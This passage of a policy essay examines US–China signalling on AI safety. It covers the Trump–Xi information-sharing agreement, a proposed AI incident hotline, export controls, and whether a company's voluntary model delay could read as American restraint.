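Governments have so far been more willing to talk about AI dangers than to slow down. Condon reports that when President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, they agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and to coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits what either country builds. Both are more like the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 than the test ban, though a private channel could make later initiatives easier to interpret.

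Trump also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said it was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way. This severely limits what a company can signal to Beijing. Anthropic can delay its own models, but it can't make a concession on behalf of the United States. Chinese officials who see Anthropic wait six weeks will also see its competitors carry on, so they have little reason to treat the delay as American restraint. Lifland's pause would need the support of the US government, which has rejected it.

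Export controls complicate the message further. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chips. Keeping some leverage is consistent with Osgood's advice that initiators retain their power to retaliate. But the controls are already in force, so Beijing may see an American call for both sides to slow down as an attempt to preserve a lead. Reagan said much the same of the Soviet test moratorium in 1985.

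The incident hotline would be a smaller first step. The United States could announce that it will report every serious incident involving an American frontier model within a set number of days, describe the first one in enough detail to be embarrassing, and invite China to do the same. The disclosure might also reveal a weakness in a particular system, but it would not slow any research. If China replied with a real incident of its own, outside researchers could check some of the details, and both governments could move on to sharing test results. Silence would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that China had nothing to report or that it had chosen not to report.
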